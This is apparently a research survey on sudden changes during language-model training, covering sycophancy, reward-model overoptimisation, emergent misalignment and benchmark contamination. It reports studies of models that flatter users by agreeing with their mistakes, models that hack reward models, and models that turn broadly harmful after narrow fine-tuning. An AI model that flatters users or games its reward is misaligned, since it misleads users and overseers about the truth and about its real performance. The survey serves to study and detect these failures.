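Shapira and colleagues point out that a few overrated answers can reverse the direction of change as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake in half its answers and corrects it in the other half. The reward is 1 for corrections and 0 for most agreeing answers, but the reward model mistakenly gives a reward of 3 to one in a hundred agreeing answers, perhaps because they are long and confident. The best model then behaves as follows:

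| β | Share of agreeing answers |
|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 50% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 89% |

Moderate optimisation makes the model more truthful, because corrections receive a higher reward on average. Under stronger optimisation, the few overrated answers dominate. Someone who tested only down to β = 1 would see steady improvement, with no warning of the reversal. Like the flattery example, this shows how behaviour can change steeply, but it doesn't establish that any circuit changed.

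Miao and colleagues looked for signs of reward hacking in the activity of a reward model they designed to discard information irrelevant to preferences. They trained four language models with RLHF and used GPT-4 to identify hacked answers. In the reward model's activity, hacked answers lay far from the fine-tuned model's answers, while normal answers stayed close. They use the share of these outliers to monitor how severe the hacking is during training. The measure depends on the design of their reward model, because the outliers did not appear in a standard one. It also reflects how the reward model represents the answers, not the circuits of the language model that wrote them. The separation between hacked and normal answers does not show that hacking begins suddenly.

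### Why models learn to agree with users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is wrong. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a prominent case from April 2025, when OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o that uncritically mirrored users' sentiments. A change like this is sudden for users because a company has replaced one model with another, so it doesn't show how quickly the behaviour developed in training.

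Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to raters who favour agreement. If the reward model reproduces their preferences exactly, it scores agreeing answers above correcting ones by an average margin equal to the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time for every such pair. The margin is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so a model that had agreed with 10% of false claims would now agree with about 86%.

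To see how common such biases are, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then generated several answers per question with another model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they generated more answers, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on questions where agreeing answers scored higher, and less often on the rest. This supports their explanation, because the same optimisation made agreement more or less frequent depending on the reward.

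Agreement and length can both act as shortcuts in preference data. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites work by Moya and colleagues, who found that training on ties, pairs of answers rated equally good, reduces DPO's overall reliance on such shortcuts. A tie between a long answer and a short one is evidence that length does not matter. If training treats the tie as a 50% preference for each answer, the loss is lowest when both have the same reward. *Selective Tie Learning* adds a way to choose the ties that reduce this reliance most.

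### Which training stage makes a model sycophantic?

Many researchers blame preference tuning for sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three models whose developers released checkpoints from every stage: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They measured how often each model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, shared the user's opinion on a contested question, or protected the user's self-image when giving advice. The scores before and after preference tuning were:

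| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sharing the user's opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference tuning increased sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Before preference tuning, the fine-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high as they did afterward. OLMo 3's largest increase in shared opinions, 11.7 points, came during a later stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

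Blank and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about OLMo 3. In their test, the model gave up correct answers in 12% of cases before DPO and 32% after. They used multiple-choice questions that every model had answered correctly, followed by short objections such as "Are you sure?". Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions with increasingly forceful objections, including justifications and citations. Those objections overturned most correct answers even before preference tuning, which may have hidden an effect that appeared with gentler ones. For Tülu 3, both groups found that the model gave up correct answers slightly less often after DPO.

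Preference tuning therefore increases sycophancy in some pipelines and not in others, and the size of the effect depends on the test. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that raters' preferences may have entered indirectly through the fine-tuning data, because frontier models that had already been preference-tuned wrote much of it. Both studies compare models at the ends of training stages, so an increase between two checkpoints could have happened steadily or within a few steps.

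### Traits that spread through neutral data

Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase in OLMo 3 to one part of its preference data. In that part, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give up correct answers when users objected. Yet the full preference dataset contained almost no examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of it involved conversations with several turns, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 cases. Chosen answers agreed with the user's stance slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4% of cases).

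The loss function suggests how the trait could spread without examples. If one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

r(y) = ln(probability of y under the chosen model / probability of y under the rejected model)

DPO therefore moves the student towards whatever the first model does more often than the second. This can include behaviour that never appears in the data, if the student generalises to it from the differences that do appear.

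The researchers tested this by changing the models that wrote the answers. Across 15 new pairs of models, the log ratio of their sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Training on the original pairs alone gave a rate of 35%. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones, lowered the rate to 0.6%. Fine-tuning the student on only the chosen answers produced less than half the increase that DPO did, so the contrast between the two models contributes to the effect.

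These interventions are strong evidence that the choice of models causes the effect, but weaker evidence of what the student learns. Larger models are often both more capable and more sycophantic, so the student may be learning a range of behaviors typical of large models rather than sycophancy in particular. The signal was also spread widely through the data. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method ranked as most responsible did not reduce sycophancy.

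Blank and colleagues relate their result to subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In subliminal learning, a student model takes on its teacher's traits, such as a preference, from data that contain no reference to them. The OLMo 3 data are less controlled, because nobody had thoroughly removed references to the trait.

Nobody appears to have measured an abrupt onset for this kind of transfer. When Blank and colleagues trained students on different numbers of pairs, sycophancy followed a smooth power law, similar to the curve for how well the students learned the preferences. Students needed at least 75,000 pairs to become as sycophantic as the released DPO model. But each point on the curve is a separate student, so the trait could still appear suddenly within a single run.

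### Where agreement develops inside the model

Li and colleagues examined how a finished model comes to agree with a wrong answer. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a sentence that endorsed an incorrect option, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's option in 63.7% of cases on average. Some of the models, such as Pythia, had had no preference tuning, which is further evidence that preference tuning is not the only source of this behaviour.

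The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activity of an earlier layer to show which answer the model would give if it stopped there. In Llama 3.1 8B, neither the correct nor the suggested answer had a clear lead in the first ten layers. Around layer 19, the user's option took the lead if the prompt contained an opinion. Otherwise, the correct answer did. The researchers call this part of a "two-stage emergence", but the stages are layers the model passes through while answering one question, not periods of training.

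They also swapped activity between runs with and without the user's opinion. Inserting activity from a neutral run reduced agreement by 36%, and the reverse swap made the model agree with a wrong answer it had not been given. The swap was at layer 32, the model's last layer, where the computation is almost finished. The result confirms that the final activity determines the answer, but it is weak evidence about where the preference for the user's option begins.

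Yang and colleagues found a direction associated with sycophancy by subtracting a model's average activity when it disagreed with a user from its average activity when it agreed. Adding this direction at layer 15 of SmolLM3 raised the sycophancy of its answers from 23 to 49.5 on a 100-point scale, as scored by another model. In Tülu 3, adding it at layer 12 raised the score from 21.5 to 41.8. In OLMo 3, adding the direction hardly changed the score, but subtracting it lowered the score. An internal direction can therefore control sycophancy in at least some models. Researchers could measure activity along this direction at many training checkpoints to find out whether sycophancy develops gradually or in a jump.

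### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it behave badly much more widely, which is called emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) summarises later work in which other narrow training had similar effects. In one case, models learned to exploit reward errors on harmless tasks and then misbehaved elsewhere. In another, training on aesthetic preferences was enough to cause misalignment. The models are usually trained by supervised fine-tuning on answers that another model wrote, so they imitate that model's choices without seeing any comparisons between answers.

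The main evidence for a sudden internal change comes from Turner and colleagues (2025). They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. With a rank of 1, the addition to a weight matrix is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, which is simple enough to track as a direction that can rotate during training. According to Rao and colleagues, Turner's team found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour in this setup.

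A sharp change in a model's weights may not coincide with the change in its behaviour. Arnold and Lörch (2025) tracked behaviour with order parameters and found that it shifted well after the size of the gradient peaked, so using that peak to date the onset of misalignment would put it too early.

Rao and colleagues questioned how robust the phenomenon is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 questions about finance, each with a risky and a safe answer. Some runs switched from risky answers to safe ones and back to risky, while others went from safe to risky and back to safe. They tested both a rank-1 adapter and a larger one. Every 25 training steps, the model answered eight harmless questions 50 times each, and another model judged the 400 answers.

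Misalignment rose sharply when training on risky answers began. When the researchers switched to safe answers, misalignment dropped within 40 examples, and the model then seemed to resist further training on risky answers. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and risky answers could misalign the model again. The apparent resistance therefore came from the difference in length.

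The initial rise remained after this check, but its sharpness may partly reflect the scoring. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Answers that gradually get worse can cross such a cutoff at about the same time. Schaeffer and colleagues described this effect for test scores.

Rao and colleagues also looked for the kind of rotation that Turner and colleagues had reported. They compared the direction in which the adapter's weights moved over five steps with their direction over the previous five. In the first training phase, this measure spiked around step 200, but the spike did not correspond to the misalignment scores. In later phases, the measure only fluctuated irregularly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. They conclude that the internal signal does not reliably track the behaviour, though they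 do not claim that emergent misalignment is unreal.

Their comparison is flawed because the spike comes from a run with the rank-1 adapter, while the misalignment scores come from the larger adapter. The two may have changed at different times for that reason alone. The delay that Arnold and Lörch found would also make a mismatch in timing less surprising. Even so, a signal that appears in one phase of training but not the next, on the same kind of data, is a poor basis for predicting when a model will become misaligned.

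## How contaminated data produces memorised answers and false jumps

A model's test score can also jump because its training data contained the test. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, count paraphrases, translations and discussions of test questions as contamination, as well as exact copies. Exact copies get in when developers scrape a benchmark's own files from the web. Blog posts and teaching materials bring in looser versions, and some fine-tuning datasets imitate benchmark questions. These grades of contamination help a model to different degrees:

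| What the training data contain | What the model can do with it |
|---|---|
| The question, word for word | Recite the question, but it still has to find the answer |
| The question with its answer or solution | Recite the answer |
| A paraphrase with the answer | Recite the answer if it connects the two wordings |
| A translation with the answer | Recite the answer if it connects the two languages |

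The looser grades shade into ordinary learning, since a textbook exercise of the same type as a test question is legitimate practice.

### A jump as copies accumulate

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately contaminated training data with MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained models with 34 to 344 million weights on web text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test. Models trained on up to ten copies scored about as badly as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, the score jumped to its ceiling. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training data.

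The researchers then reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers. No model scored above 0.04% on either version, so the high scores came from reproducing memorised solutions. But models this small cannot solve competition problems anyway, so the result does not show whether a more capable model that had memorised a problem could also solve a reworded version.

The jump comes partly from all-or-nothing scoring, which has a large effect on long answers. A model that gives each token of a stored solution a probability of 0.95 has only a 0.6% chance of producing 100 tokens without a mistake, compared with 90% at 0.999. The main test also created a threshold by having the model always choose the most likely token. When the models instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the scores of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40, with the largest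 drops on long solutions. The jump also looks sharper on a plot than it is, because the number of copies rises tenfold between the flat part and the ceiling.

Training on fresh data weakens a model's memory of test questions it has already seen. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found that 12 copies of a question can stop having a significant effect if the model trains on enough other text. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), 144 copies still had a significant effect after further training on five times the compute-optimal amount of data, which is usually taken to be 20 tokens per weight.

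A contaminated model can get worse on the test while its ability improves. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems. This lowered the test loss of models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test set, but raised it for models that had seen more. On problems with changed numbers, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 cases. The contaminated models were learning something general while forgetting the solutions they had memorised.

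### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode that text with the model's help, and the number of bits saved measures how much information about the text the model stores. To rule out general knowledge, they trained small transformers on random strings, which have no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704.

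As the researchers added strings, the total saving grew and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 strings. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text. Its capacity is about 1/1,900 the size of that text, so it cannot have memorised more than a small part of it.

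A leaked test is tiny by comparison. The MATH test has about 1.4 million tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that their clean models could not get below a loss of 3.594 on it, which is 5.2 bits per token. At that rate, the whole test takes up 7.3 million bits, which is 0.025% of the larger model's capacity and only 6% of the capacity of a model with 34 million weights. Capacity therefore limits how much of the web a model can memorise, but it hardly affects whether the model can memorise a benchmark, which depends far more on repetition.

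Estimates of how much a model can memorise differ between studies. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the figure of 3.6 bits per weight with an estimate of about 2 bits by Allen-Zhu and Li, who used invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained transformers on random labels and found 0.78 bits per weight. Even at that rate, storing the MATH test would take only 0.12% of the capacity of a model with 8 billion weights.

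The studies that *FictionalQA* (2025) summarises consistently find that larger models also memorise after fewer repetitions. However, larger models do not necessarily generalise faster. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) gave the same additional training to Pythia models of different sizes. The larger models memorised the new material faster but were slower to extend it correctly to related categories.

Morris and colleagues write that "grokking" begins when the training data exceed a model's capacity. They are comparing separate models trained on datasets of different sizes, which predict new text better once the dataset is too large to memorise in full. Here, grokking means a late change within one training run, after the model has memorised its training data.

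### Repeated data and copying circuits

Contamination is one case of repeated data, and repetition can also affect a model's performance on other text. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens. In their main series, 90% of the tokens were unique and the rest came from a small set of repeated texts. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million weights perform about as well as a model half its size. Repeating a larger set a few times, or a tiny set very many times, harmed performance less.

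Repeated training data harmed copying most. Hernandez and colleagues tested this ability on a paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times. When repeated texts made up 3% of the training data, at the most harmful number of repetitions, models copied as badly as models a third their size trained without repeated data. Judged by general test loss, they had lost at most 15% of their effective size. Their induction heads, the circuits that continue earlier patterns, were also weaker. The researchers suspected that memorising the repeated texts used up a large share of the network's capacity.

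Later work confirmed the damage but made this explanation less certain. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with current training budgets and models of 34 to 344 million weights. The loss on new text again peaked at an intermediate number of repetitions, about 1,400 for the smallest model and 155 for the largest. At that peak, the largest model did no better than one trained on clean data with 67% of the compute.

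In that model, the most harmful set contained about 4.5 million tokens. Storing them at 4 to 5 bits each would take less than 2% of the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured. A short training run may not make all of this capacity usable, but it still seems unlikely that memorisation filled the network. Chudnovsky and colleagues found a similar peak in a linear regression, which has no attention heads, so such a peak can occur without damage to induction heads. That damage may still explain why copying suffers more than other abilities.

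The researchers fitted a formula for how the peak shifts with model size. It predicts that the most harmful number of repetitions is about seven for a model with 8 billion weights and less than one for a model with 70 billion. The second result is impossible, so the trend must stop holding at some model size.

Other kinds of repetition are harmless or useful. Chudnovsky and colleagues cite work by Muennighoff and others in which repeating an entire dataset up to about four times did almost no harm. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that repeating data works better than adding more when models learn from long worked solutions. The paired-token experiments of Zucchet and colleagues showed that repetition can make induction heads form faster, with a risk of overfitting. The effect of repetition on a copying circuit therefore depends on what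 is repeated, how often and when.

### Random rewards and Qwen2.5-Math

The best-studied suspected case of contamination involves reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, known as RLVR. The model normally earns a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math improved on standard tests such as MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. The same training produced little improvement in Llama models.

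Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the experiment and got the same contrast. They then gave the models only the first 60% of each test question and checked whether they could reproduce the rest exactly:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
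| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen correctly answered only 2%.

A model can sometimes complete a passage it has never seen, so a high completion rate alone does not prove memorisation. The comparison between the two AIME tests is strong evidence of it, because they are competitions of the same kind from successive years and the completions disappear for the newer one. A general ability to guess how mathematical questions end would work on both tests.

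### A test on fresh arithmetic

Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps to test whether random rewards help on problems the model cannot have memorised. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 5-step and 10-step problems, with 700 problems for training and 300 for validation each time. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by its original version. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, while inverted rewards quickly ruined performance.

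The researchers conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500 and that mathematical ability does not. The first half of this is plausible, but the comparison is less clean than it looks. The correct answers were often long decimals that the model almost never matched exactly, so the researchers gave partial credit:

reward = 1 − ½ × min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny constant. If the correct answer is 100 and the model gives 100.5, it earns about 0.75. Correct rewards therefore carried more information here than the usual 0 or 1. Long decimal calculations also require different skills from competition problems, so a gain on only one of them may not come from memory.

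Wu and colleagues also propose how random rewards could strengthen memorised answers. The training algorithm, GRPO, stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved more than 20% up or down from its previous value. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, while the lower limit of 0.68 can still stop a fall. Random updates therefore tend to raise the token's probability. A token at 0.5 can hit both limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so the updates roughly cancel. On this account, Qwen already gave the memorised answers high probability, and its score jumped once it learned the expected answer format. But the same bias would strengthen any well-established behaviour, including a sound method of solving problems.

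### Inside the model: answer retrieval

Yan, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) looked for the memorised answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They first measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token and is lower for text the model predicts better. As they trained the model with rewards for incorrect answers, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell but that of the full text rose, which means the model was getting better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the questions.

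Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, served as controls. The two perplexities rose together in both models. Qwen's perplexity stayed high on LiveMathBench.

Qwen changed gradually across the four checkpoints the researchers examined (steps 0, 50, 100 and 150), though these are too far apart to rule out a jump between them. Wu and colleagues describe a sharp rise in MATH-500 accuracy under random rewards, but this could again be a threshold effect. Yan and colleagues tested the network's layers on the trained model, so their results do not show whether the retrieval circuit developed suddenly.

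For these tests, they treated questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before the reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They copied activity from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer. This restored the correct answers up to layer 20 and stopped working at layer 21. Because copying also worked at early layers, this test does not single out layers 18 to 20 as the source. Two other measurements point more directly to those layers. The paths of leaked and other questions through the network diverged fastest there, and a linear probe separated the two groups best at layer 20.

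Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to this signal. For one question whose answer was 4, a signal appeared at layer 19, and layer 23 then strongly promoted "4". In a failed attempt at the same question, the later layers still promoted "4", but the signal at layer 19 was weaker and the model answered 3.

To test this account, the researchers replaced trained weights with the original ones only in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that process each position separately.

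| Version of the model | Leaked MATH-500 questions | Leaked MinervaMath questions |
|---|---|---|
| After reinforcement learning | 98% | 88% |
| Layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| Original model | 78% | 50% |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500, more than resetting the later layers did. But keeping the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22 gave 46% on MinervaMath, below the original model's 50%. These layers are therefore important for the gain but do not produce it by themselves.

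The choice of questions also raises doubts. By the researchers' own definition, the original model should have failed every leaked question, yet it answered 78% of those from MATH-500 correctly. Both can be true only if the researchers scored the model under different settings. They also treat MinervaMath as contaminated, although the model completed only one of that benchmark's 272 truncated questions in the test by Wu and colleagues.

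Yan and colleagues next scaled the activity of ten MLP units in a layer. At layer 18, turning them down lowered accuracy on the contaminated tests by 3.8 points, and turning them up raised it by 4.4. On clean questions, scaling had no consistent effect. These shifts are small, and in a sweep over all 28 layers, several others showed swings at least as large. The method also used the correct answers to choose the units, so it cannot detect memorised answers when the correct answers are unknown.

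A more selective version intervened only when a probe at layer 19 detected signs of leakage. It intervened on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that had changed from wrong to right, but on none of the 100 LiveMathBench questions. Accuracy on those 128 fell from 100% to 85%. This is good evidence that some of the new successes depend on the circuit, but the model still answered 109 of the 128 correctly.

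In a smaller Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, resetting layers 18 to 20 cut accuracy on 38 leaked questions from 39.5% to 2.6%. The newer Qwen3-8B could also complete truncated questions, but copying activity between its versions did not produce the pattern seen in Qwen2.5-Math.

### Remembering an answer or knowing how to find it

Both groups also found signs that the training taught format or brought out existing skill. Wu and colleagues found that the original Qwen2.5-Math did much worse when they wrapped questions in the official chat template. Much of its apparent gain from training came from adapting to this template, and its score rose only to about the level it had already reached without one. Yan and colleagues saw a small gain on LiveMathBench, where memory should not help. Correct, incorrect and random rewards all improved answers to the same questions, which the researchers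 attribute to better formatting or ability the model already had but wasn't using.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, distinguish remembering an answer from learning how to answer. A model that applies a familiar method to a new problem is generalising, even if it has practised on many similar problems. The researchers tested this with newly generated arithmetic word problems and decided every reward by a coin toss. They proved that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct.

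Their most telling experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, one OLMo-2 checkpoint improved from 20.5% to 68.5% on proper questions in the best of 32 runs. It never got above 23% when the whole prompt was random tokens. The training prompts contained no questions whose answers the model could have recalled, so the gain must have come from something more general, which the researchers suggest may be real skill or just a better way of producing answers.

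Mao and colleagues then applied the method to checkpoints from different points in OLMo-2's training. Each run lasted 500 steps.

| Checkpoint | Average gain with correct rewards | Average gain with random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (34 billion tokens) | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pretraining (3,896 billion tokens) | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | Large | 26.8 points |

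The starting model mattered even when the training material was identical. The researchers trained both later checkpoints on the same set of answers with random rewards. The mid-training checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average, and the pretraining checkpoint gained 2.9.

The ability to benefit from random rewards appears abruptly at the start of mid-training, but it is unreliable. The average gain of 26.8 points came mainly from four of eight runs, and the average effect at each of the twelve mid-training checkpoints ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Mid-training also switches from mostly web text to a selected mixture with more task-focused material, so the new data may have caused the jump. The researchers did not look for a matching change in the model's circuits.

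These results weaken one of the controls in the contamination studies. Yan and colleagues used OLMo-2 7B as an example of a model that does not benefit from misleading rewards, yet some of its checkpoints improve greatly when the rewards are random. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Yan and colleagues rewarded incorrect answers. But a gain under random rewards does not by itself indicate contamination, and a model that does not improve in a few runs may still be able to.

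## How to tell the causes apart

A sudden rise in a test score is compatible with several causes, so a diagnosis has to rest on comparisons that come out differently for each. The typical predictions are:

| Observation | Shortcut learning | Grokking | Preference imitation | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on fresh items | Rises if they contain the shortcut | Rises late | Behaviour changes, but accuracy may not | Hardly changes |
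| Score on items where the shortcut points the wrong way | Low until the real feature takes over | Rises with the score on other unseen items | Falls if the model learned a cue such as length or agreement | High on leaked items, because the model recalls the answer |
| Timing relative to fitting the training set | Shortcut early, real feature later | Long afterwards | During preference tuning, with no fixed relation | As the model memorises the leaked items |
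| Response to weight decay or preference strength | Mixed effects of decay | Stronger decay usually shortens the delay | A smaller β in DPO or RLHF allows larger changes, sometimes steeply | No distinctive prediction |
| Effect of removing the suspect data | Less reliance on the shortcut | Longer delay, or no generalisation | Weaker behaviour, though removing selected pairs may not be enough | Gain disappears on leaked items only |

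Weight decay is the least useful for telling the causes apart, because its effect on shortcuts varied so much between networks. Items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer are more informative, as the minority examples in the XOR proof showed.

### How a leak can hide grokking

In grokking, the score on unseen items rises after the network has memorised its training set. On leaked items, the score rises with memorisation, because those items are part of the training set. If a share c of a supposedly held-out test has leaked, then after memorisation

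measured score = c + (1 − c) × score on the clean items

Suppose a network memorises its training set by step 1,000 and learns the general rule at step 10,000. On a clean test, its score jumps from near zero to 100% at step 10,000. If 30% of the test has leaked into the training set, the score is already 30% at step 1,000. If the whole test has leaked, the score reaches 100% at step 1,000 and shows no delay. The reversed pairs in the modular addition experiment by He and colleagues had a similar effect.

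A late rise does not prove grokking either. Developers often change the data mixture partway through training, and if the leaked items arrive with the new mixture, the score on them will also rise late. Researchers therefore need to compare when the score rose with both when the model first saw those items and when it fitted the rest of the data.

### Searching the training data

The most direct test for contamination is to look for the test items in the training data. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, searched the public training corpus of OLMo-2 for MATH-500 problems. The corpus contained a 15-word run from the middle of the problem for 183 of the 346 problems long enough to have one. It contained a 25-word run, which is very unlikely to match by chance, for 77 of 219. Few of these passages appeared in a large collection of general web text, so most of the copies were in data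 chosen for mathematics.

A match in the training data shows that the model could have learned the question, but not that the answer appeared with it or that the model remembers either. The absence of a match is also inconclusive, because a search for exact wording misses paraphrases and translations.

Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders have to check indirectly whether it contained test questions, and their methods can disagree badly. Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They flagged 13.8% of the questions because the search results contained much of the wording and the correct answer. They then hid a word or a wrong answer option and asked six models to fill it in. By this test, the models had memorised 72.5% of the questions on average.

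The web search probably misses some copies, but the higher figure is hard to believe. A model can often guess a hidden word from the rest of the sentence, so the researchers' baseline of picking a word at random from the whole vocabulary is far too low.

### Asking the model to finish a question

The truncated-question test provided the main evidence that Qwen2.5 had memorised MATH-500 problems. It needs no access to training data. Anand measured how often the test is wrong, using seven models and 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models.

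The models never completed any of these newer problems exactly after seeing 40% or 60% of the text. After seeing 80%, they completed 8.6% of them exactly, or 6.2% counting only the 2026 problems. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m + n", which may be all that is left after an 80% cut. The main result for Qwen2.5-Math came from a 60% cut, so the exact completions at 80% do not undermine it.

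Leaving the model only a few words to complete also distorts results on MATH-500 itself. Anand used a looser criterion here, ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the test flagged 5.5% of problems when at least 25 words were left and 31.5% when at most eight were left. Anand recommends showing no more than 60% of a question and leaving at least 15 words.

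Comparing models helps to separate memory from good guessing. Anand counted a completion as specific to one model only if models from other families mostly failed on the same problem. This cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4%, and left at most 1.6% for the models outside its family. But if every family has memorised the same popular question, this method will misclassify it as easy to guess.

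The test can also miss contamination. Anand tested two R1-Distill models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math models, and they showed almost no specific recall of MATH-500. The fine-tuning may have removed their memory of the exact wording while preserving the benefit of having seen the problems. Nobody has shown that the benefit survived, so Anand treats this as a possible miss.

There is more direct evidence that later training hides leaks. According to Anand, *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows that a brief stage of reinforcement learning can conceal contamination from supervised fine-tuning. When a model that already reasoned step by step was trained on leaked worked solutions, detectors did little better than chance. Passing a completion test is therefore weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

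### Rewritten and newly written items

Rewriting a question tests whether a model depends on the question's exact form. A paraphrase changes only the wording, while changing the numbers also changes the answer, so a model that recites the old answer will be wrong. The small contaminated models of Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues failed on both kinds of rewritten question, but partial drops in accuracy are harder to interpret.

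Reddy M and Karmakar rewrote 100 MMLU questions. Average accuracy across the six models fell by 5.1 percentage points on paraphrases and by 7.0 points when the new version described key terms indirectly. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and some may have been harder or less clear than the originals. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 8.9 points on the paraphrases. With 100 questions, each accuracy score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the results for individual models provide little evidence.

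Writing new test items after training avoids exact copies of training data, but the new items need to match the old test in topic, format and difficulty. One way to check the match is to run a version of the model saved before the jump on both tests. If it scores about the same on each, a later gap between the scores is unlikely to come from difficulty alone.

Even a recent test may contain problems that a model saw in training. Anand notes that MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems, found that versions of several AIME 2025 problems had been online before the contest. A test may also be newer than one model's training data but older than the next model's. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that detection methods can find past contamination but cannot guarantee that a benchmark will stay uncontaminated.

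### Membership inference

Membership inference is the task of determining from a model's output probabilities whether a particular text was in its training data. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a text from the training data gets a higher score than an unseen one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

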